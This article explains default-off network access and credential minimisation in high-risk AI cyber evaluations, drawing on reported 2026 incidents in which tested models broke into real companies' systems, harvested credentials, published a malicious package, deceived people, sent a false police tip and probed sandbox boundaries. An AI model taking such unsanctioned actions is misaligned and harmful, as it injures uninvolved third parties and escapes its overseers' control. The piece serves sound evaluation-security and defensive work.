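# Default-Off Internet Access and Minimal Credentials in High-Risk AI Evaluations

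## Background: high-risk evaluations, network routes and credentials

Default-off internet access is a rule that the machines an AI model works on during a test cannot connect to the outside world until someone has decided, in writing, that the test needs a connection. Credential minimisation is a similar rule for passwords, keys and tokens. A test starts with none that work on live systems, and its designers add as few as the task requires, each with the narrowest access and shortest lifetime that the task allows. Both rules matter most for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

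### What the tests measure

AI developers, specialist companies and government institutes run these evaluations, often before a model's release. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the purpose is to learn in detail what a model can do, so that the developer can design suitable safeguards and release it safely.

A written exam would measure hacking ability poorly because breaking into a machine takes a long series of attempts, most of which fail, and each attempt depends on what the last one revealed. Testers therefore give the model a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), a programming language and room for many hours of work. If the limit on that work is too low, a failure reflects the limit more than the model's ability. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint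 exercise by national AI institutes, testers gave the models a shell, Python and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

Such testing usually consists of capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the model must break into a test machine and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Cybench, the collection used in the joint exercise, has 40 of these tasks at professional level, and Anthropic began its own cybersecurity evaluations with the same collection in February 2025. Each task sets a goal but deliberately leaves the method open, because finding a method is most of the skill. As a result, anything the model's machine can reach is a possible way to the flag.

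A cyber range is a simulated network of machines built for attack and defence exercises. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), for example, combines attacks on web applications with an intruder's later steps, such as moving through a company-style internal network. Unlike a single task, which tests whether a model can find one weakness, a range tests whether it can string several together. Designers add realistic detail to improve the measurement, but Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking target therefore gives the model no clear evidence that it has left the simulation.

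### Why testers reduce the safeguards

Released models usually come with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies and block dangerous ones. If a model fails an attack in a test with a classifier running, evaluators cannot tell from the score whether the model lacked the skill or the classifier stopped it. This matters because anyone who later gets around the classifier can use whatever skills the model has. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July disclosure about a security incident that it switches off its production classifiers in such tests to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities".

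"Reduced safeguards" covers several set-ups, so a reader comparing tests needs to know which one applies. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can switch off developers' classifiers because the developers treat it as a trusted partner, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In each case, the score is for a configuration that the public does not get.

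Anthropic says that running a model without the released product's safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The test environment has to prevent the harm that the product's filters would otherwise prevent.

### One run, part by part

Take a hypothetical suite of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, each attempted 50 times: 2,000 evaluation runs per model. An evaluation run is one attempt by a model at one task, from first prompt to stop. The repeats are there because the same model may solve a task on one attempt and miss it on the next. If it succeeds half the time, ten runs estimate that rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and fifty runs bring the error down to about 7. Rare successes need the repeats even more. A model that solves a task on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of showing it at least once in ten runs, and a 64% chance in fifty. (The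 joint exercise used ten runs per task.)

A run begins with the harness, the software that passes the model its task, carries out its tool calls and records the result. One widely used harness is *Inspect*, an open-source framework that UK AISI develops with Meridian Labs. The harness reads the prompt, the files the task needs and the correct flag. It then starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model's commands run, and a separate target machine that holds the flag. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* labels the target "victim" in its configuration examples.

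Next the harness sends the prompt to the model through the model API, the interface through which the developer's servers accept text and return the model's reply. The model runs on separate hardware outside the sandbox and produces text. When that text contains a request to run a command, the harness runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the transcript and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on messages, tokens, time or cost. A small program called the scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag.

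| Part | Job in the run | Network route it needs | Credentials it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Reads the transcript and writes the next step | None of its own | None |
| Model API | Carries text to and from the model | Incoming connections from the harness | A way to check the harness's key |
| Harness | Runs the loop and keeps the record | Outbound to the model API | A key or token for the model API |
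| Sandbox | Executes the model's commands | Internal route to the target | None, unless the task supplies fictional ones |
| Target machine | Holds the flag | Internal route to the sandbox | Fictional accounts only |
| Scorer | Compares the answer with the flag | None | None, but it must keep the flag from the model |

In the example suite, then, only the harness needs a real key and a connection beyond the test environment. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents the split between harness and sandbox as a security feature, because every command comes from outside the sandbox. This protection is incomplete because the harness reads whatever the sandbox sends back, and UK AISI expects that a model may one day use that channel to attack the harness.

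### Where routes and credentials enter

Outbound access, which engineers call egress, is a machine's ability to open connections to systems outside its own environment. A sandbox's network setting controls only some of these connections. UK AISI warns that in Inspect, the "no network" option for a container (a lightweight kind of sandbox) restricts only the processes inside that container. Tool code runs in the harness, which has its own connection. A web search tool therefore still works when the sandbox has no network access, and a custom tool can open a connection that nobody considered part of the test.

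A sandbox can also reach the internet through services it is allowed to use. Many tasks need software packages, so testers often provide a package server inside the test network. If that server fetches missing packages from the public internet, it gives the sandbox an indirect route to the internet. Testers can restrict connections with an allowlist, which names the destinations a machine may reach and blocks the rest. An allowlist that includes a connected package server permits less than open access, but the network is not closed because the indirect route remains.

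A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. It is a production credential if it works on live systems that real people use or that hold real data. The harness's key for the model API is the one credential that nearly every run needs, and in the simplest Inspect set-up it is stored in the settings of the computer that runs the harness. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, protects the key more strictly in its own platform, Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the trusted process that runs the harness has only a short-lived token, never the provider's key, and the sandbox has neither a key nor the address of the service that accepts one. This arrangement uses a form of credential broker, which is a trusted process outside the sandbox that makes authenticated requests for the run.

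A sandbox can expose credentials that nobody deliberately put there. Cloud providers let a program request temporary credentials from a fixed internal address, and those credentials carry the permissions of the machine the program runs on. A command run by the model in a sandbox could therefore obtain the machine's permissions. To prevent this, METR blocks two such addresses on Amazon's cloud for every sandbox on Hawk's default system, whatever the individual task requests.

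Network routes and credentials each affect how much access the other gives a model. A database password is of little use in a sandbox that cannot reach the database. With a route but no password, a model can still get into any poorly protected system on the internet, and a production credential also gives it access to well-protected systems.

### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

The reasons for denying access by default are much older than language models. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for protecting information stored in computers from unauthorised use, and two of them underlie the practice described above.

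The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The system denies access by default, and its rules list the conditions for granting it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

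The argument is that mistakes are easier to notice when access is denied by default. If a system allows only what is listed, a mistake tends to block someone who should have access, and that person notices. If it allows everything except what is listed, a mistake tends to let someone in, and normal use may never reveal it. For example, if the example suite's allowlist omits a server that one task needs, all 50 runs of that task hit the same error, and anyone who reads the transcripts can find the cause. If the suite instead uses a blocklist that omits a destination it should block, all 2,000 runs can finish with normal-looking scores, and nobody has a reason to investigate.

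The argument for a closed default is somewhat weaker for evaluations than for ordinary computing. An office worker who cannot open a file complains, but a model that cannot download a tool may try something else and fail, and the failure is then counted as a lack of skill. A closed default still protects outsiders when it goes wrong, but the measurement can be wrong without anyone noticing unless testers look for blocked requests.

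In current evaluation software, the default determines whether a sandbox has internet access when a tester forgets to configure the network. If a tester supplies no configuration file for a Docker container, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. UK AISI notes that a file supplied by the tester replaces the generated one entirely, and that Docker allows outbound internet access by default. A supplied file that omits the network setting therefore leaves the container with internet access. On Hawk, a sandbox with no network configuration can reach only the cluster's internal name service and the other machines in the same run.

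Credential minimisation follows the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. This reasoning holds whether or not a model has bad intentions, which is useful because testers may not know that in advance.

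The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later turned both ideas into controls that an organisation can adopt and audit. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), which NIST last revised in 2020, covers information systems in general. Its "deny by default — allow by exception" control applies to both incoming and outgoing traffic. Its least-privilege control extends to processes that act on a user's behalf, a description that fits commands run for a model.

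A neighbouring control on external telecommunications services is a good model for exceptions. NIST asks organisations to document each exception to their traffic policy, including the need for it and how long that need will last, to review exceptions regularly, and to remove those that are no longer justified. An access exception in an evaluation is likewise a documented, limited and expiring permission to use a network route or credential that the test would otherwise withhold.

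### Open by mistake, open on purpose, broken out of

Accounts of AI systems reaching the internet during tests often conflate three situations. In the first, someone leaves a route open by mistake. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration at the testing company Irregular connected environments meant to be isolated. In the second, testers open a route on purpose, as UK AISI did so that agents could download tools. In the third, a model breaks out of a closed environment, as OpenAI's models did in the July 2026 evaluations described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

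The effect of a default-off rule depends on how a network route came to exist. When testers open a route on purpose, the rule requires them to record a reason and a limit. When a route is open by mistake, the rule helps only if someone checks that the network behaves as intended. A breakout starts from an environment that already follows the rule, so preventing one depends on how well the barriers hold and how few connected services the model can reach.

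## Why access starts switched off

Testers have to choose a network setting before they know what a model can do, because the test is meant to find that out. The previous model gives them some idea, but a model does not need much skill to harm an outsider. In the 2026 incidents described below, models entered real companies' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

The safeguards that would normally catch this are off, and testers cannot simply switch them back on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) ran the cyber classifiers of three newer models over transcripts from three of those incidents. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the task instructions describe an attack. Leaving such a classifier on would protect outsiders, but it would end nearly every run before the model had done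 anything worth measuring.

Capture-the-flag tasks also reward persistence, because a model scores zero if it stops at the first obstacle but may still find the flag if it keeps looking for another way in. Testers want the model to persist inside the test environment, but the scorer would also accept a flag found through somebody else's server. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this as "selection pressure towards persistence and creativity". It adds that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task has no solution.

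A small pilot can also miss rare behaviour that the full suite will probably contain. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 run out of 2,000. A tester who watches 50 pilot runs has a 2.5% chance of seeing it, but the example suite of 2,000 runs has a 63% chance of containing it at least once. Real test programmes are at least this large. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Rare behaviour is therefore most likely to appear in the bulk of the testing, when people have the least time to read transcripts.

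A closed network limits who can get hurt, even though the model behaves the same way. If a model guesses passwords on a sealed network, its attempts are only recorded in a transcript. If a route to the internet is open, the same commands can break into a company that doesn't know about the test. The environments that Irregular built lacked this protection because a route was open by mistake.

### The incidents in Irregular's environments

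Irregular builds test environments and runs evaluations for several leading AI developers. Between July and September 2026, four of its customers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic, whose models are called Claude, has published the most detail.

Anthropic describes four incidents across seven runs. Every prompt included the false statement that the model had no internet access. The prompts also set no limit on where the model could look for the flag. In each run, one model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

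| Model | Runs | What went wrong in the task | Effect on outsiders | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model could not get the flag from its fictional target, which had nearly the same name as a real company | The model took credentials and several hundred rows of live data; in one run it also deleted a user account | No run stopped on the grounds that the system was real; in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
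| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Task documents named a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that the model had published; the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour; the session later timed out while the model was preparing another |
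| Internal research model | 1 | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | The model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and left a remote-control script | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model accidentally made its own target unreachable | The model took administrator control of a third party's system, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information | The run used up its token budget |

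In three of the four incidents, the model had run out of ways to finish the task inside the test. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the run going. A tester who read only the final actions would not see that this fault was partly why the model persisted.

The Mythos 5 incident harmed a security company that nobody had targeted. According to Anthropic, the model had no information that the company existed when it published the package. The company's scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and installing this one ran the model's code. A model with access to a public service can therefore affect anyone who uses that service, and testers cannot list those users in advance.

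These incidents also show how an open network undermines credential minimisation. In the Mythos 5 run, credentials inside the test environment made internet access possible. Once online, models collected working credentials from outsiders' systems and used them to gain further access. Withholding production credentials protects much less if the model can find other credentials online.

OpenAI's case is very similar. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that models had reached the internet when they should have had no access. The fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials for the site and used them to operate it. Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published.

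Meta's admission followed on 5 August, in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reported that Meta blamed the internet access on a mistake by its evaluation partner. Google came last, with Sabin (2026) reporting in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two.

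Irregular writes that some of these models targeted the same victim, the domain with the clashing name. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI systems had left.

### Irregular's account

Irregular says it normally checks invented company names against real companies and websites, but this time the check missed a little-known domain. The evaluation was meant to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a production database, and the instructions gave the model the target's name and internal addresses. In most runs, the model stayed inside the simulation. When it left, it usually did so late, often hundreds of turns into a run. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

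Irregular's account does not fully match Anthropic's. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the early Opus 4.6 was working on yet another challenge in the same environment. The open network could be the one issue behind all of them. But Irregular's explanation of the name clash covers only part of what Anthropic reported, since neither the Mythos 5 incident nor the internal model's incident began with a clashing name.

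It is also unclear what the network setting should have been. Irregular says it unintentionally made internet access available, but also that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. A source told Sabin that the AI developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations of how these "typically internet-enabled evaluations" would run.

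If that source is right, the incidents are a good argument for enforcing the default in the network itself, not just assuming that access is off. The tests appeared to work because connections were open. Had they been blocked, any task that needed the internet would have failed and exposed the misunderstanding.

The prompts in these tests stated that there was no internet access, but a prompt cannot block a connection. The tests therefore do not show that a default-off policy fails.

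### What the transcript reviews found

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began looking for such cases. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs: the four by Opus 4.7 and one each by Mythos 5 and the internal research model.

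Anthropic had used AI agents for the search to save time, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan found signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, in 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

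METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and reported in August that the initial scan had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

The delays in detection matter more to the case for default-off access than the totals do. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three July incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. A review months later can help victims repair the damage, but it cannot prevent it.

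### How likely is such a run?

Six affected runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If each run independently has that chance *p* of being affected, the probability of at least one affected run among *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is about 8% for the example suite's 2,000 runs and 57% for ten such suites, or 20,000 runs. A developer that tests several versions of several models could reach ten suites fairly quickly.

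Other reasonable ways of counting give quite different answers:

| Assumption | Chance per run | One suite (2,000 runs) | Ten suites (20,000 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three incidents in 141,006 runs, counting the four Opus 4.7 runs once | 1 in 47,000 | 4% | 35% |
| Six affected runs in 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 8% | 57% |
| Irregular's upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 86% |
| Six affected runs, if only a tenth of the 141,006 had an open connection | 1 in 2,350 | 57% | Over 99% |

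None of these figures is a forecast. The last row is purely hypothetical, but it shows how much the risk depends on the number of runs with a working route to the internet, which Anthropic has not published. Claude *could* have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but they may not all have had an open connection. If few of them had a working route, the risk in those runs was much higher than 1 in 23,500. Casar complained in September that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 figure covers.

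The formula also assumes that affected runs are scattered at random, but four of the six came from one evaluation with an unlucky name. Suppose one task in the example suite has such a fault, and the model attacks an outsider in 4% of its attempts at that task but never in the other 39 tasks. The 50 runs of the faulty task then have an 87% chance of producing at least one attack, and the other 1,950 runs have none. An average over the whole suite describes neither group. Fixing the faulty task would remove the risk.

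Six is also a small number, so a 95% confidence interval would stretch from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 even if the runs were independent. The seventh run can't be included because nobody has published the size of the transcript set it came from. Dividing seven by 481 million would give 1 in 69 million, but the 481 million include so much other material that the figure would be meaningless for hacking tests.

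Testers cannot use this arithmetic to work out the risk of a particular suite, but it does show that "fewer than 1 in 10,000" is little reassurance to someone planning 20,000 runs. The risk also falls on people who do not benefit from the test and were not asked whether they accept it.

### Can the model's own judgement replace a closed network?

An open connection would matter much less if models reliably noticed that they had reached a real company and stopped. Some evidence suggests they can. Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had entered real companies' systems, according to Sabin, and so did Anthropic's internal research model. In July, Anthropic noted that the most recent of its three models was the one that stopped, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it wanted more testing before drawing that conclusion.

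In further testing, researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had originally backed off and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these reruns. Anthropic now acknowledges that the original outcome may have been luck. A small chance of stopping at each step could still add up to a good chance of stopping eventually, but only if the model's decisions are fairly independent, and Anthropic does not know whether they are.

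Anthropic also simulated the incidents to compare models. An AI auditor gave each model a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet. The task could only be solved by going outside its stated scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

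These rates may not hold in the real world. The auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, which pushes the rates up, and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions come up in practice. The experiment's internet was also simulated, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly reasoning that it was. They might behave better on a network they recognised as real. That possibility is not very reassuring, though, because Mythos 5 repeatedly described the public internet as a simulation during the real incident.

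The experiment may also rank models poorly. Opus 4.7 acted harmfully in 22% of the simulated runs, less often than either newer model, yet it is the model that attacked a real company in four separate runs. Anthropic has reservations about using the results to rank its models precisely.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether its successors did better because of training or because they recognised that they were in a test. If recognition explains much of the improvement, testers cannot count on it when a model does not think it is in a test.

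If one task like the simulated one were added to the example suite and run 50 times, about 15 of those runs would be harmful at Opus 5's rate of 31%. At a tenth of that rate, the chance of at least one harmful run would still be 79%. For the model's judgement to keep that chance below 1%, it would have to fail in fewer than about 1 in 5,000 attempts at such a task. Nothing that Anthropic has published comes close to demonstrating this, and doing so would take many thousands of runs.

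A model's judgement also depends on the information it has, and in these tests the testers gave it false information. Researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript just before the point where the model committed to publishing the malicious package. When they added evidence that the network was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet kept it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. A tester who knows enough to write that line already knows that the network is open and could close it.

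Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It usually recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a researcher's note that access was prohibited stopped it completely. Good instructions and judgement are worth having, especially if a barrier fails or a test needs a live connection. But they worked here when someone had correctly anticipated the mistake, which a closed network does not require.

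### Operational failure or alignment failure?

The parties also disagree about whether this was an operational failure, meaning a mistake in how people set up and ran the test, or an alignment failure, meaning a mismatch between the model's behavior and what its developer intended. Anthropic's position on this has changed considerably.

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models had been told they had no internet access, and they pursued their assigned task rather than a goal of their own. On 31 August Anthropic described an operational security failure and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. By 9 September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said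 they were. It now calls the behaviour misaligned but still treats the configuration error as the immediate cause.

The most persuasive evidence for the change comes from a test in which researchers showed each output Mythos 5 had received during the incident, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence but mostly did not while working on the task. The researchers' attempts to read the model's internal state support this conclusion, but Anthropic treats them as only weakly suggestive.

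Others still favour the operational explanation. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) argues that one misconfigured test environment is a supplier-management problem, and that a model that behaves aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what it was asked to do. Irregular does not think its main incident reveals anything notable about any particular model, because the site was so easy to break into. Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment either, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

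This view also has experimental support. When researchers gave the internal research model a permitted way to abandon a broken task, it did so in every rerun, within four turns of finding that its target was offline. A better harness might well have prevented that incident even with the network open.

But the set-up cannot explain everything, because different models behave differently in the same position. Researchers placed several models at the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to its plan and sampled one further turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. (The comparison does not always favour the newer model. At the corresponding point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined.)

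Training seems to explain some of the difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It released the other version, partly because its employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. Because this admission reflects badly on Anthropic, its revised view is more credible than its July one. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff.

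The dispute matters less for the decision about internet access than for how strong the isolation has to be. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that holds under either explanation. If the only problem was a wrong setting, correcting it is enough, but if some models also push past signs that they should stop, testers should expect them to try to get past the closed network as well. In a separate simulation, Anthropic gave models coding tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 did not try at all.

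## Deciding which tests the rule covers and what each one needs

A developer's tests range from written exams to simulated break-ins, and strongly isolating all of them would take a lot of engineering time, so testers first sort them by risk. They then list what each test needs to work, because many connections are there only out of habit.

### What makes a test risky

The main things to check are the model's capability, its safeguards, the kind of task, the number and length of the runs, and how close the test environment is to live systems.

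A more capable model can do more damage and is more likely to get past a barrier. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI, this means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

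More capable models do not seem to be more restrained. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to see whether models would cheat. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. Low capability is still a poor reason to leave a network open, since exploiting weak passwords was enough in several of the 2026 incidents. Capability is more useful for deciding how strong the barriers must be.

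Reduced safeguards and offensive tasks usually go together, but they add risk in different ways. Reducing safeguards removes a filter that might have stopped an attack. An offensive task gives the model a reason to attempt one and makes an attack on an outsider look like normal progress to someone skimming the transcript.

Even a small test can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. More runs create more chances for something to go wrong. So do longer runs, and the models in Irregular's tests usually left the simulation late.

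A test's closeness to live systems depends on its network routes, credentials and shared machines. Testers should count other people's systems as well as their own. The evaluations in Anthropic's July disclosure ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic, but the open network route led to other companies' systems.

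### How the factors combine

The expected number of harmful runs is *n* × *q* × *h*, where *n* is the number of runs, *q* is the chance that a run has or finds a working route to an outside system, and *h* is the chance that it then harms someone. Closeness to live systems mainly affects *q*, while safeguards and the type of task mainly affect *h*. Greater capability and longer runs can raise both, and greater capability also makes any harm worse.

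Suppose the example hacking suite and a web-research test both have open connections, so *q* is 1, and *h* is 1 in 10,000 for hacking and 1 in a million for research. The hacking suite's 2,000 runs would produce 0.2 harmful runs on average, while a million research runs would produce one. I invented these values of *h* to illustrate how a large programme of ordinary tests can cause more incidents than a small programme of dangerous ones, although the incidents would probably be milder.

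It is safer to let a single serious feature, such as an offensive task, put a test in the top tier than to score each factor from 1 to 5 and take the average. Averaging would be a mistake because the factors multiply. UK AISI's 43 runs, for example, would get a low score for quantity, which would pull down the average for a test in which a fifth of the runs went wrong. Testers also rarely know *q* or *h* in advance.

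### Where organisations have drawn the line

In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published criteria for which tests are covered, and they combined the factors differently. Anthropic's criteria require several features at once. It asks outside organisations to adopt its practices if they test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and the practices apply in full to cyber-related evaluations that use the partner's own harness, sandbox or agents. Anthropic says it also follows the practices internally. Customers who use safeguarded models are exempt. The criteria initially did not cover partners who can use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards outside evaluations, and Anthropic said it was developing companion practices for them.

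OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applies the company's strictest security safeguards to any work involving Astra or the company's specialised cyber models, and to all other cyber-related work, whichever model it uses. A coding test of Astra therefore gets the same protection as a hacking test of a weaker model. OpenAI requires monitoring more widely, for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for "higher risk evaluations".

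UK AISI began with its "highest-risk" cyber evaluations, which it paused after its incident. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it committed to tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of its test design. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation activity.

Anthropic then widened its own line because of behaviour in much more ordinary work. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour:

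- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL shorteners, services that replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

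According to a Ukrainian news report by Syzov (Сизов, 2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the agents were working on problems that required them to find material online, and one of them sent the Philadelphia police false information about a homicide. Anthropic found the cases in a review that started in July. It acknowledged that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

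In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Reports differ slightly on when it will return. KLVI's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) says the restriction will last until Anthropic's monitoring can effectively detect such behaviour. The headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) gives a stricter condition, that Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. The difference matters because a monitor can detect that a model has sent a false police tip without having prevented it.

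The restriction applies only to evaluations that Anthropic runs itself, so outside testers presumably remain under the August practices. It does not apply to internal use of Claude, which the October report also covers. OpenAI made a related change to training later that month. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now work with a stored version of the web.

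The table applies three of these lines to hypothetical tests, each run by a developer on its own premises.

| Test | Anthropic, August | OpenAI's strictest tier | Anthropic, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example suite, pre-release model, reduced safeguards | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Example suite, released model with its safeguards on | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ordinary coding test, model at Astra's level | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
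| Web-research test, less capable general model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last row most resembles the work that led to the October restriction, and only the widest line includes it.

### How wide should the line be?

The October cases are the best argument for applying the rule to a wide range of tests. A model looking for an obscure fact can run into a paywall, a broken form or a badly protected server, and may try to get around it. A rule that covered only hacking tests would miss such cases. Wide coverage also protects against mistakes in classifying tests and setting them up. When Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations of pre-release models, "cyber and otherwise", it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

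One argument for applying the rule only to cyber tests is that all four serious incidents came from them, even though Anthropic's wider transcript search covered many other kinds of test. If the aim is to prevent break-ins at other companies, a rule for cyber tests addresses most of the known problem.

A wide restriction also takes staff time and delays research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then had to review the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI says meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and weeks later a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. It is moving safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the restrictions had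 delayed some of the research meant to make models safer.

Staff may also try to get around a rule they think is pointless. A researcher who waits a week for permission to download a harmless dataset could run the next test on a personal computer, where there is no monitoring. It is hard to know how common this is, because such a test leaves no record in the official system. Anthropic is at least using controls to stop employees from unintentionally running agents with weaker protections.

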